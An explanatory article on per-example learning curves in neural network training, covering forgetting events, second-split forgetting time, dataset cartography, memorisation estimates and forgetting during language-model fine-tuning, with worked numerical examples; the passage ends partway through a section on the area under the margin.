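# Per-example learning curves: forgetting events, example difficulty and the clustering of loss trajectories

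## What a per-example learning curve records

A per-example learning curve shows how well a neural network handles one example at successive points in its training. The example might be a photograph with its label, or a single word that a language model has to predict from the words before it. People who train networks usually watch one curve for the whole dataset, the average loss, which tends to fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Many of the thousands or millions of individual curves behind it look nothing like the average. Researchers collect these curves to find mislabelled data and to work out when in training a network learns particular things.

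### Training, loss and margin

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written θ. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how wrong the network's predictions on them are (the loss $\mathcal{L}$), and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

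$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the direction of the step, and η is the learning rate, which sets its size. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step, which lets anyone later run the network as it was then. A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Different seeds give different networks, so a per-example curve always describes an example in a particular run.

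A classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, for every input. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, $y$, so $\ell = -\ln p_y$. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69 to the loss.

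*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines the margin as the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. With two classes, the margin $m$ and the probability of the correct class $p_y$ determine each other, because $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. With more classes, the same $p_y$ can go with a positive or a negative margin. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 is right if every other class gets less than 0.4, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5.

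Language models fit the same scheme, because predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) is classification with a class for every token in the vocabulary. Each example is a token in context, meaning one position in one text together with the words before it, so the same word in two sentences gives two curves. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, collected curves for a million such tokens in each of five training runs, taking ten tokens from each of 100,000 sequences. They recorded surprisal, which is the same loss with the logarithm in base 2, so 1 unit of ordinary loss is about 1.44 bits. A uniform guess over their vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a surprisal of 15.6 bits, compared with 1 bit in a two-class task.

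### The trajectory matrix

Together, the curves form a table called the trajectory matrix, with one row per example and one column per checkpoint. In the invented matrix below, for a two-class task, each cell gives the probability of the correct label, with the loss in brackets.

| Example | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (0.51) | 0.8 (0.22) | 0.9 (0.11) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.98 (0.02) |
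| B | 0.3 (1.20) | 0.4 (0.92) | 0.6 (0.51) | 0.8 (0.22) | 0.9 (0.11) | 0.95 (0.05) |
| C | 0.4 (0.92) | 0.7 (0.36) | 0.4 (0.92) | 0.6 (0.51) | 0.3 (1.20) | 0.7 (0.36) |
| D | 0.2 (1.61) | 0.1 (2.30) | 0.1 (2.30) | 0.2 (1.61) | 0.1 (2.30) | 0.1 (2.30) |
| Mean loss | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

No single example quite follows the irregular improvement shown in the bottom two rows. The network gets A right from the beginning. B follows the same path as A two checkpoints later (its last four values are A's first four). The network gets C right and then wrong again, twice. It never gets D right, and D's loss ends higher than it started.

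Both averages barely change between checkpoints 2 and 3 because the network learns B and forgets C, and the two changes cancel. The bump at checkpoint 5 is just as misleading. It comes entirely from C and D, whose probabilities halve, while A and B keep improving. By checkpoint 6, D alone makes up 84% of the summed loss, so the average mostly reflects one example that the network can't get right.

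This may be because D has the wrong label, or because it is a hard case with the right one. *Loss Knows Best* (2026), which applies loss curves to the frames of annotated videos, reports that visually difficult but correctly annotated frames can keep a high loss across many checkpoints, much as wrongly annotated ones do.

The average of four examples is visibly jagged, but over a million examples the jags cancel. Chang and colleagues saw the loss on the whole corpus fall smoothly while the loss on single tokens dropped and rose suddenly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) explain that many abrupt falls at different times add up to a smooth curve, and that the more falls there are, the harder each is to see. An aggregate curve can also hide abrupt changes in whole groups of examples. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on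 Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives curves for families of tasks, with 20 held-out examples per family and 20 checkpoints. For one of the models, accuracy rose on 164 families, fell on one, and stayed at zero at every checkpoint on 11. Some families jumped abruptly from failure to high accuracy, but the aggregate curve did not show these jumps.

Many methods reduce each row of a trajectory matrix to a score. One such score is the forgetting count, the number of times the network goes from right to wrong on an example, which is two for C and zero for the others. Another is the mean probability along the row, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) call "confidence" in *Dataset Cartography*. It is 0.87 for A and 0.13 for D. The scores discard different information. Sorting C's six values from lowest to highest leaves its mean at 0.52 but reduces its forgetting count to zero.

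Clustering compares the rows and groups examples with similar curves. Whether A and B belong in one group depends on whether the method compares curves by shape or by timing.

The columns can be compared too. Each column describes the network at one moment by its performance on a fixed list of examples, and the mean of a column of losses is one point on the ordinary loss curve. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) kept the whole column instead of averaging it. They took one token from each of 10,000 texts, so every checkpoint became a list of 10,000 log-probabilities. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which such lists vary most. Plotting the checkpoints along the two main directions shows training as a path on a plane.

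### Loss, correctness and the moment of measurement

The same training run can yield quite different matrices, depending partly on what is recorded in the cells. Correctness is easy to interpret but coarse. Swayamdipta and colleagues point out that with *E* epochs, the share of epochs in which the network gets an example right has only *E* + 1 possible values. They trained for six epochs on SNLI, a set of 549,368 sentence pairs, so that score sorts all the pairs into seven bins. Whether a change in probability affects correctness also depends heavily on where it happens. Between checkpoints 4 and 5, the probabilities of C and D both halve and both losses rise by 0.69, but only C changes from right to wrong. A slip from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as the same event as C's change, though it adds just 0.04 to the loss.

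Loss has its own bias, toward confident mistakes, as D's share of the total shows. It is still the natural choice for language models, because with 50,000 possible answers even a good prediction may have a low probability. Chang and colleagues preferred surprisal because it separates small values. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 look nearly identical, but their surprisals differ by 3.3 bits.

The curve also depends on when checkpoints are saved. With only checkpoints 2, 4 and 6 of the table, C's values are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, so the network appears to learn C and never forget it. With only checkpoints 1, 3 and 5, the values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so the network appears never to learn C, though C and the network are the same in both cases.

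Storage and evaluation limit how many checkpoints a study can use. Chang and colleagues saved 222 in each run of a million steps, spaced 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. Early spacing matters because models change quickly at the start of training. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens that their models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop, and around step 1,000 the models' predictions came closest to plain word frequency. Olsson and colleagues had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints for their small models but only 14 or 15 for their large ones, which they say made the shape of the large models' curves harder to judge.

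Researchers who rely on public models can use only the checkpoints that were released. Pythia, a family of language models released for research on training, has 154 checkpoints per model: step 0, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), Olmo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000 of its first training stage, and SmolLM3 has one only every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. Step counts can also mislead when comparing runs, because the number of tokens per step varies: 1,000 steps cover 33 million tokens in the runs of Chang and colleagues but about 2.1 billion in Pythia.

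Researchers can either pause training to measure every example at a checkpoint or record the network's prediction whenever an example comes up in a batch. Toneva and colleagues define a forgetting event as a change from correct to incorrect between two consecutive updates. Applying that definition literally would have required running the entire dataset through the network after every update, so they checked each example only when it appeared in a batch, just before the update that used it. This adds almost no computation, because training needs the prediction anyway. But it gives only a lower bound on the number of forgetting events, because it misses cases where the network forgets an example and relearns it between two appearances.

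In-batch recording also makes columns harder to compare, because the network's parameters change during an epoch and the values in a column therefore come from different versions of the network. A separate pass avoids this. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) describes one over all 60,000 training examples every half epoch. But a separate pass is uneven too, because the network trained on some examples much more recently than on others. Papers don't always make clear which method they used. Swayamdipta and colleagues define confidence with the parameters at the end of each epoch, but they also list as an advantage that training produces all the numbers without extra computation, which fits in-batch recording better.

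### Training examples and held-out examples

What a curve means depends most on whether the network trains on the example. Suppose B is a training example and the probability of its answer climbs from 0.3 to 0.95. The network may have learned a pattern from other examples that also covers B, which is generalisation, or the updates on B may have taught the network that one answer, which is memorisation.

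Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, put this in terms that make the mixture explicit. Let $Y_c(x; g)$ be the model's performance on example *x* at checkpoint *c* if training uses *x* at step *g*, and $Y_c(x; \infty)$ its performance at the same checkpoint if training never uses *x*. They define memorisation $\tau_{x,c}$ as the difference between the two. Rearranged, the definition reads

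$$Y_c(x; g) = Y_c(x; \infty) + \tau_{x,c}$$

The left side is the curve of a training example. The first term on the right is what the curve would have been without training on *x*, and the second is what training on *x* added. For a held-out example the second term is zero by definition, so its curve records only what the network has learned from other data (provided that no copy of the example is in the training set). For a training example, a single run shows only the sum of the two terms. Memorisation can account for all of the learning, since networks can fit a dataset with completely random labels (a result Toneva and colleagues cite), and such labels contain no pattern to generalise from. So B's climb to 0.95 is not, on its own, evidence that the network has learned anything general about examples like B.

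One way to separate the terms is to train many models on random subsets of the data. Following earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines memorization of an example *x* as the expected accuracy on *x* of models whose subset includes it, minus that of models whose subset doesn't. This works for single examples but takes a lot of compute, and Lesci and colleagues object that it describes an architecture averaged over many runs, when the question is usually about one model.

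Their alternative uses difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. Suppose the mean loss on a group of texts is 3.0 just before the model trains on them and 2.6 some time later. Over the same period, the mean loss on held-out texts falls from 3.1 to 2.8. The method attributes 0.3 of the 0.4 drop to general improvement and the remaining 0.1 to memorisation. This assumes that the first group would have improved as much as the held-out texts if the model had not trained on it, and that training on a text has no effect before it happens. The method gives averages for groups of texts, not values for individual texts.

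Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia models, using 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints within the first epoch. All groups showed some memorisation right after the model trained on them. For many groups it was no longer statistically detectable by the end of the epoch, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, none of it lasted. The groups were small samples, so an undetectable effect may still be there. Larger models retained more, and retention was greatest for the groups used last in training. When a language model sees each text once, the curve of a training text is therefore a held-out curve until the step that uses the text, and afterwards it often drifts back toward one. An image classifier's curves have no held-out stretch after the first epoch, because the model trains on every image again in each epoch. Toneva and colleagues trained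 theirs for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

The distinction also affects what "forgetting" means. Chang and colleagues use the word for long-term rises in surprisal on tokens from text outside the training set. A model can't lose its memory of a text it never saw, so it must have lost some more general ability to predict that text. C's fall from 0.7 to 0.4 must be a loss of this kind if C is held out. If C is a training example, either term may have fallen, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

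## Forgetting events: examples learned and then lost

A network can get a training example right in one epoch and wrong in the next. Toneva and colleagues counted how often this happens to each example. They started from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns one task and loses it when it then trains on another. Each batch in stochastic gradient descent is like a small task, so they wanted to know whether something similar happens within a single dataset.

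### Counting the events

Let $\text{acc}_i^t$ be 1 if the network classifies example *i* correctly after *t* updates, and 0 otherwise. A forgetting event occurs when $\text{acc}_i^t > \text{acc}_i^{t+1}$, and a learning event occurs when $\text{acc}_i^t < \text{acc}_i^{t+1}$. An unforgettable example is one that the network gets right at some point and never gets wrong afterwards.

The algorithm of Toneva and colleagues keeps two numbers for each example, its last recorded correctness and a running count. Both start at 0.

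1. Draw a batch.
2. Check whether the current network classifies each example in the batch correctly.
3. If the stored value is 1 and the new value is 0, add 1 to the example's count.
4. Store the new value.
5. Update the network on the batch and return to step 1.

An example that the network never gets right never triggers step 3, so it ends with a count of 0, just like an unforgettable one. To distinguish them, Toneva and colleagues rank never-learned examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

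The count of forgetting events is a lower bound, because the algorithm misses any forgetting that the network reverses between two appearances of the example. At most 100 events can be recorded in 200 epochs, because the network has to relearn an example before it can forget it again.

Example C in the matrix above has two forgetting events over six checkpoints. If we keep only the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints, it has none and looks unforgettable. If we keep only the first, third and fifth, the network never gets it right, and C moves to the top of the ranking.

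### What the counts measure

Toneva and colleagues applied the algorithm to MNIST (handwritten digits), permuted MNIST (the same digits with the pixels of every image rearranged in the same way) and CIFAR-10. They trained with five seeds on each dataset and counted the images that were unforgettable in all five runs. There were 55,012 on MNIST (91.7% of the training set), 45,181 on permuted MNIST (75.3%) and 15,628 on CIFAR-10 (31.3%). On CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), they found only 3,809 (7.6%). Harder tasks seem to have fewer unforgettable images, although CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class as the other datasets.

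Forgetting counts correlate strongly across training runs, which suggests that the events are not just accidents of batch order. Toneva and colleagues trained with ten seeds and found an average correlation of 89.2% between the counts of two runs. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five and added up the counts in each, the totals correlated at 97.6%.

They also estimated how many forgetting events would happen by chance. They copied the network before training, and at every step they shuffled the gradient computed for the original and applied it to the copy. The copy took steps of the same size as the original's, but in random directions. It forgot no example more than twice, and it forgot most examples less than once on average. This control probably understates the role of chance, because a network that moves at random classifies few examples correctly, and it can only forget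 those. The agreement between seeds is better evidence that the counts reflect something about the examples.

Toneva and colleagues found that the examples a network forgot most often also tended to be the ones it got most badly wrong when it forgot them. For each example, they averaged the margin over all its forgetting events, which always gives a negative number. The rank correlation between this average and the number of events was -0.74, which suggests that frequently forgotten examples are not just trivial cases whose probability keeps slipping from 0.51 to 0.49 and back. The number of events was less strongly correlated (0.56) with learning time, the presentation at which the network first gets the example right. Networks learned many forgettable examples within the first three or four presentations and lost them later.

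In another experiment, they randomly divided 10,000 CIFAR-10 images into two halves and trained for 20 epochs on each half in turn. Performance on the half not in use dropped somewhat, even though both halves came from the same distribution. They then put 5,000 images with no forgetting events (unforgettable images) in one half and 5,000 with at least one (forgettable images) in the other. Training on the unforgettable images reduced performance on the forgettable ones much more than in the random split, but training on the forgettable images hardly affected performance on the unforgettable ones. Training on forgettable images seems to teach a network much of what it needs for the unforgettable ones, which fits the finding that many unforgettable images can be left out of training.

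### Wrong labels and rare examples

The unforgettable images in CIFAR-10 show simple scenes, such as a plane against a clear sky. The most forgotten images, such as one of a truck on a brown background, have unusual features. Wrong labels also increase the number of forgetting events. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10, the most forgotten images were among those with changed labels, and none of the images with changed labels was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels. But adding heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, without changing their labels, gave a similar distribution of counts. So we can't tell from a high count whether the label is wrong or the image is hard.

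A network can forget an example because of the updates it makes on other examples before seeing that one again. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", training on it raises the probability of "dog" for that image, and training on the correctly labelled cats lowers it again. The network can also forget a correctly labelled photograph of the only hairless cat in the dataset. The other cats look too different to help much, and updates on small, short-haired dogs may pull the network toward the wrong answer, so it has to relearn the image more or less from scratch each time. Both photographs accumulate forgetting events, so the count alone doesn't show whether an example is mislabelled or just unusual.

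Toneva and colleagues found that each of the 36 most forgotten images in CIFAR-100 appears in the training set more than once, with different labels. One picture is labeled both "girl" and "baby", so an answer that is right for one copy is wrong for the other.

A wrong label doesn't guarantee a high forgetting count. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) added wrong labels to five image datasets and tested how well several scores identified them. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 0.5. Forgetting counts reached 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.30 on CIFAR-100, where mislabelled images mostly had *fewer* forgetting events than the rest. Maini and colleagues suspect that networks learn mislabelled examples so late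 that there is little time left to forget them. This is plausible given their training schedule, which generally stopped after five epochs of perfect training accuracy and never went past 100 epochs, half as many as Toneva and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

### Second-split forgetting time

Maini and colleagues propose removing an example from training and measuring how long the network continues to get it right. They divide the data at random into two halves and train a network on the first until it classifies every example there correctly. Then they continue training the same network on the second half only, and after each epoch they test it on the first. The second-split forgetting time of example *i* is the earliest epoch from which the network never again predicts its given label $y_i$:

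$$\text{ssft}_i = \min\{\,t^* : \hat y_i^{\,t} \neq y_i \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\,\}$$

If the results over six epochs are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, the forgetting time is 5. Similarly, the first-split learning time is the earliest first-stage epoch from which the network always gets the example right.

During the second stage the network no longer trains on the example, so its prediction for that example depends on what the second half contains. The second half has many correctly labelled cats, and training on them pushes the network toward the true answer for the cat labelled "dog". It has nothing similar to the hairless cat, so that prediction only drifts. If an example is difficult but of a common type (Maini and colleagues call these "complex"), the second half contains more examples of that type with correct labels, and training on them keeps the prediction correct.

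Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with two classes. Let $a_m(t)$ be the classifier's score for a mislabelled example after *t* epochs on the second half, with the sign chosen so that a positive score means the wrong label it was trained on. Then

$$a_m(t) = \log T + c + \xi(t) - k\mu^2\, W(t)$$

Here *T* is the number of epochs in the first stage, *c* is a bounded remainder and ξ is noise with mean zero. $W(t)$ is the accumulated weight of the updates on second-half examples from the same group as the mislabelled one, and $k\mu^2$ measures how strongly members of that group resemble each other. Since $W$ only grows, the last term eventually turns the score negative, and the classifier switches to the true label. The score of a rare example has no such term, because the second half contains nothing from its group. So for a period, the classifier has very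 probably forgotten the mislabelled example but not the rare one. With unlimited training it forgets the rare one too, and its answer for that example is equally likely to be right or wrong. The proof assumes that the second half has no mislabelled or rare examples, which won't be exactly true of real data.

These are the AUC values for finding wrong labels in the experiments on real images. "Share correct" is the share of first-stage epochs in which the network classifies the example correctly, and "confidence" is the probability it assigns to the label over the same epochs.

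| Dataset | Forgetting count | Learning time | Share correct | Confidence | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and forgetting time combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
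| EMNIST | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

Second-split forgetting time is far better than the forgetting count on every dataset. In Maini and colleagues' own results, it outperforms all the other baselines only on Imagenette, although they claim it does so on all five datasets. Share correct is slightly better on MNIST and EMNIST and clearly better on CIFAR-100, and confidence is slightly better on CIFAR-10. Combining learning and forgetting times gives the best or joint best result on every dataset.

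The table compares mislabelled examples with all the others, most of which are easy. There is less evidence on telling mislabelled examples from rare ones. Maini and colleagues built a 20-class task from CIFAR-100 in which each class had five subclasses, with sizes falling from 500 images to about 32. Over 20 random arrangements, learning time correlated strongly with subclass size but forgetting time barely did, which suggests that rarity alone doesn't cause early forgetting. But even the smallest subclass would have about 16 images in the second half of the data, so none of these images was as isolated as the rare examples in the proof. The experiment also had no mislabelled examples for comparison.

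In the direct comparison, which used synthetic data, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. This result depends on the mislabelled examples being of common types. When Maini and colleagues mislabelled examples from rare groups instead, the forgetting times were close to those of correctly labelled rare examples. Forgetting times can therefore be used to distinguish a mislabelled ordinary cat from a correctly labelled hairless one, but probably not a mislabelled hairless cat from a correctly labelled one.

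Networks can also forget examples early for reasons other than a wrong label. A network trained to tell horses from planes soon forgot planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, apparently because it had relied on the background. But Maini and colleagues list ten sentences from film reviews that a language model forgot within three epochs, and all ten had wrong labels. "Lacks depth", for example, was marked positive.

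The forgetting times correlate at 0.81 between seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times, but they depend heavily on the learning rate of the second stage. If that rate is very low, the network forgets almost nothing, so all examples look alike. If it is too high, the network may forget the whole first half at once.

### Test examples lost late in training

Networks also lose examples that they never trained on. Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, define the forget fraction $F_e$ as the share of the test set that a network gets right at epoch *e* and wrong at the final epoch *E*. The reverse share, wrong at *e* and right at the end, is $L_e$. The two give the change in test accuracy:

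$$\text{acc}_E = \text{acc}_e + L_e - F_e$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the network may have learned 5% of the examples and forgotten none, or learned 12% and forgotten 7%. The forget fraction compares only two moments, so it doesn't count examples that the network forgets and later relearns. Example C has two forgetting events but would never add to the forget fraction, because the network gets it right at the last checkpoint.

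Stern and Weinshall trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. All the classifiers forgot part of the test data, even when test accuracy never fell. Some of the forgotten images must be borderline examples that happened to be misclassified at the end of training, but random flips wouldn't explain why the final network also misclassified many images that it had classified correctly for a large part of training.

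They interpret this forgetting as overfitting that is confined to certain kinds of image and hidden by gains elsewhere. Two results support this interpretation, because theory predicts overfitting when models are large or datasets are small. The forget fraction grew with model size across three sizes of one network on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it was much larger when the network had only 10% of the training data.

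They also examined training on data with many wrong labels, where test accuracy can rise, fall while the network memorises those labels, and then rise again, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. The second rise came mostly from test examples that the network had been getting wrong before the fall, and it never relearned many of those it had forgotten. Averaging the final network's predictions with those of earlier checkpoints recovers some of the forgotten examples. In one configuration this raised accuracy on TinyImageNet from 64.95% to 66.98%.

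### What language models forget in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on narrower data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models on reasoning problems and saved eight checkpoints per run. They counted the benchmark questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly and the last one answered wrongly. The results in their main table range from 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions. (The abstract has "of final errors", but the definition and the table refer to all questions.)

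Lucky guesses inflate the top figure. It comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions on which the final model got 25.3% right, about as well as guessing. Eight independent guesses at such a question include a correct one 90% of the time, and the last guess is correct 25% of the time, so guessing alone would give a forgetting score of about 65%. Luck explains much less on MATH-500, where the model has to work out the answer without options, and forgetting scores there ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%.

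Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for luck explicitly. They compare each question before and after a stage of training, and let *F* be the share that goes from right to wrong. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *k* options, then at accuracy *a* it is right by luck on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. They estimate the forgetting due to chance as

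$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

and subtract it from *F*. Suppose accuracy is 60% both before and after, with four options, and 12% of the questions go from right to wrong. Chance accounts for 5.3 points and leaves 6.7. This correction is probably too small. It assumes that lucky guesses later fail at the overall error rate of 40%, but these are questions that the model didn't know, and if it still doesn't know them it will fail 75% of the time. On that assumption chance accounts for 10 of the 12 points.

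Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. If their correction is too small, actual forgetting was even lower than they reported.

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may still have the information. Harmon and colleagues saw a model specialised in code answer ordinary questions and then continue into program code, which made the answers hard to extract. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a more controlled case, in which models learned to predict sequences generated by an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules when generating sequences, but they could still interpret those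 rules in context and use them for prediction. This ability declined only after much longer fine-tuning.

Which examples a model loses might depend on the example, on what the model learns next, or on the pairing of the two. To find out, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned the OLMo models separately on each of 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents from the original training data. The result is a matrix with one row per task and one column per document. They approximated its entries by

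$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_k^{(i)} \beta_k^{(j)}$$

With *r* = 1, every document has a fixed susceptibility β and every task a fixed severity α, so the ranking of documents by forgetting is the same whichever task the model learns. This single term accounts for more than half of the variation in the matrix. With *r* = 3 the share is above 69%, and the extra terms capture how particular tasks affect particular documents. On OLMo-7B, for instance, documents from the programming site Stack Overflow are forgotten less when the model learns to summarise and more when it learns certain kinds of paraphrasing. On the older Pythia and MPT models, three terms account for more than 88% of the variation, though with only 19 tasks.

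Similarity between task and document doesn't explain these patterns. Jin and Ren measured similarity of wording, internal representations and gradients, and all the correlations with forgetting were between -0.1 and 0.1. They made better predictions from past forgetting, using the results on 30 documents after a new task and the matrix for earlier tasks to predict which other examples an instruction-tuned OLMo would get wrong. Their best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A much simpler model that adds one number for the task and one for the example reached 55.8, so most of the predictable forgetting reflects general susceptibility. Mixing the examples with the highest predicted forgetting back into fine-tuning reduced forgetting significantly more than mixing in random ones.

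It is harder to predict whether a particular fact will survive a particular run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tracked the margins of 64 facts while models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained on new ones. They made small changes to the parameters at several points in a reference run and recorded how each margin responded. A linear model built from these responses predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but all five preregistered forgetting predictions based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the linear model on.

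They then looked for an upper limit on the probability of forgetting, and derived

$$U = \exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\left(V + c\,(a-R)/3\right)}\right)$$

*a* is how far the fact's margin stays above a boundary near zero in the reference run, *V* is an estimate of the variance that random batches add to the margin, and *c* is the most that noise in one update can move the margin. *R* measures how much the fact's sensitivity to nudges changes during the run. The limit applies only where *R* is smaller than *a*. Su and Zhang tested it on repeated runs with different batch orders, and it held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and seed. Setting *R* to zero extends the limit to many more facts, but this simplified version failed on 34 facts across 14 of the combinations. All 34 had an *R* at least as large as *a*. Most other facts with such a large *R* survived, so a large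 *R* means only that the linear model provides no guarantee. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. In two later preregistered studies, the full limit held in all 43 new combinations. The simplified version failed on only three facts in those studies, so most of the evidence on where it fails comes from the earlier data.

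## Scores from confidence, margin and early error

A forgetting count doesn't measure how far a probability falls, and it distinguishes examples only after a long training run. Averages of the probabilities, margins or losses retain more information from the training run. Other scores use only the errors at a single early checkpoint.

### Confidence and variability

Dataset cartography, the method of Swayamdipta and colleagues, gives every training example two coordinates and plots the dataset as a map. Let $p_i^{(e)}$ be the probability that the network gives the label of example *i* after epoch *e*. Over *E* epochs, confidence is the mean of these probabilities and variability is their standard deviation:

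$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i^{(e)} \qquad\qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_i^{(e)}-\mu_i\right)^2}$$

A third score, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the network predicts the label. All three use the label in the dataset, whether or not that label is right. The four examples in the invented matrix have these values:

| Example | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
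|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues divide the map into three regions. Examples with high confidence and low variability, such as A, are "easy to learn". Those with low confidence and low variability, such as D, are "hard to learn". Examples with high variability are "ambiguous". On the four language datasets they mapped, the easy region held the most examples. The ambiguous region contributed most to accuracy on data from other sources, and the hard region often contained labelling errors.

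They tested the last point in two ways. When they gave wrong labels to examples from the easy region and trained again, the model's confidence on those examples fell. They also checked the labels of 100 examples from each of two datasets by hand. In WinoGrande, where the task is to choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, 67% of the examples that looked suspect from their training record were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. Low confidence is therefore good evidence that an example is mislabelled or ambiguous, which agrees with the results of Maini and colleagues above.

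### Whether variable examples are ambiguous

The evidence for variability is weaker. B has the highest variability of the four examples, although the network learns it steadily and never forgets it. C, which the network forgets twice, has much less. The standard deviation ignores the order of the values, so it can't distinguish steady improvement from fluctuation. If B's curve ran backwards, from 0.95 down to 0.3, B would have the same confidence and variability.

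The standard deviation σ of a probability with mean μ can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, so it can be large only if μ is well away from 0 and 1. Its maximum is 0.5, which an example reaches if its probability is 0 in half the epochs and 1 in the rest. The network might learn such an example suddenly and permanently halfway through training, or get it right and wrong in alternate epochs.

The problem is worse when training is short. Swayamdipta and colleagues computed their maps from only five or six epochs, and they caution about the first steps of training. An example with a probability of 0.3 at the first of six checkpoints and 0.95 at the other five has a variability of 0.24, well above C's 0.16. In such a short record, high variability may mean little more than that the network learned the example after the first checkpoint.

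The name "ambiguous" is misleading if it suggests that people would find the examples unclear. If half of all readers would choose one label for a sentence pair and half the other, a well-calibrated network would give each label a probability of about 0.5 in every epoch. The pair would then have middling confidence and low variability, even though people find it ambiguous. Swayamdipta and colleagues say that their ambiguous examples are ambiguous "with respect to the model". Where several people had labelled the same example, using variability as well as confidence did little to improve predictions of how far those people agreed.

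B and C are easy to separate with the same data. B's probability moves by 0.65 in total, all of it upward. C's moves by 1.5 in total but ends only 0.3 higher than it began. Dividing the net change by the total movement gives 1 for B and 0.2 for C.

### The area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the margin instead of the probability. If $z_k^{(t)}$ is the logit of class *k* at epoch *t*, the area under the margin (AUM) of an example with label *y* is

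$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{k\neq y} z_k^{(t)}(x)\right)$$

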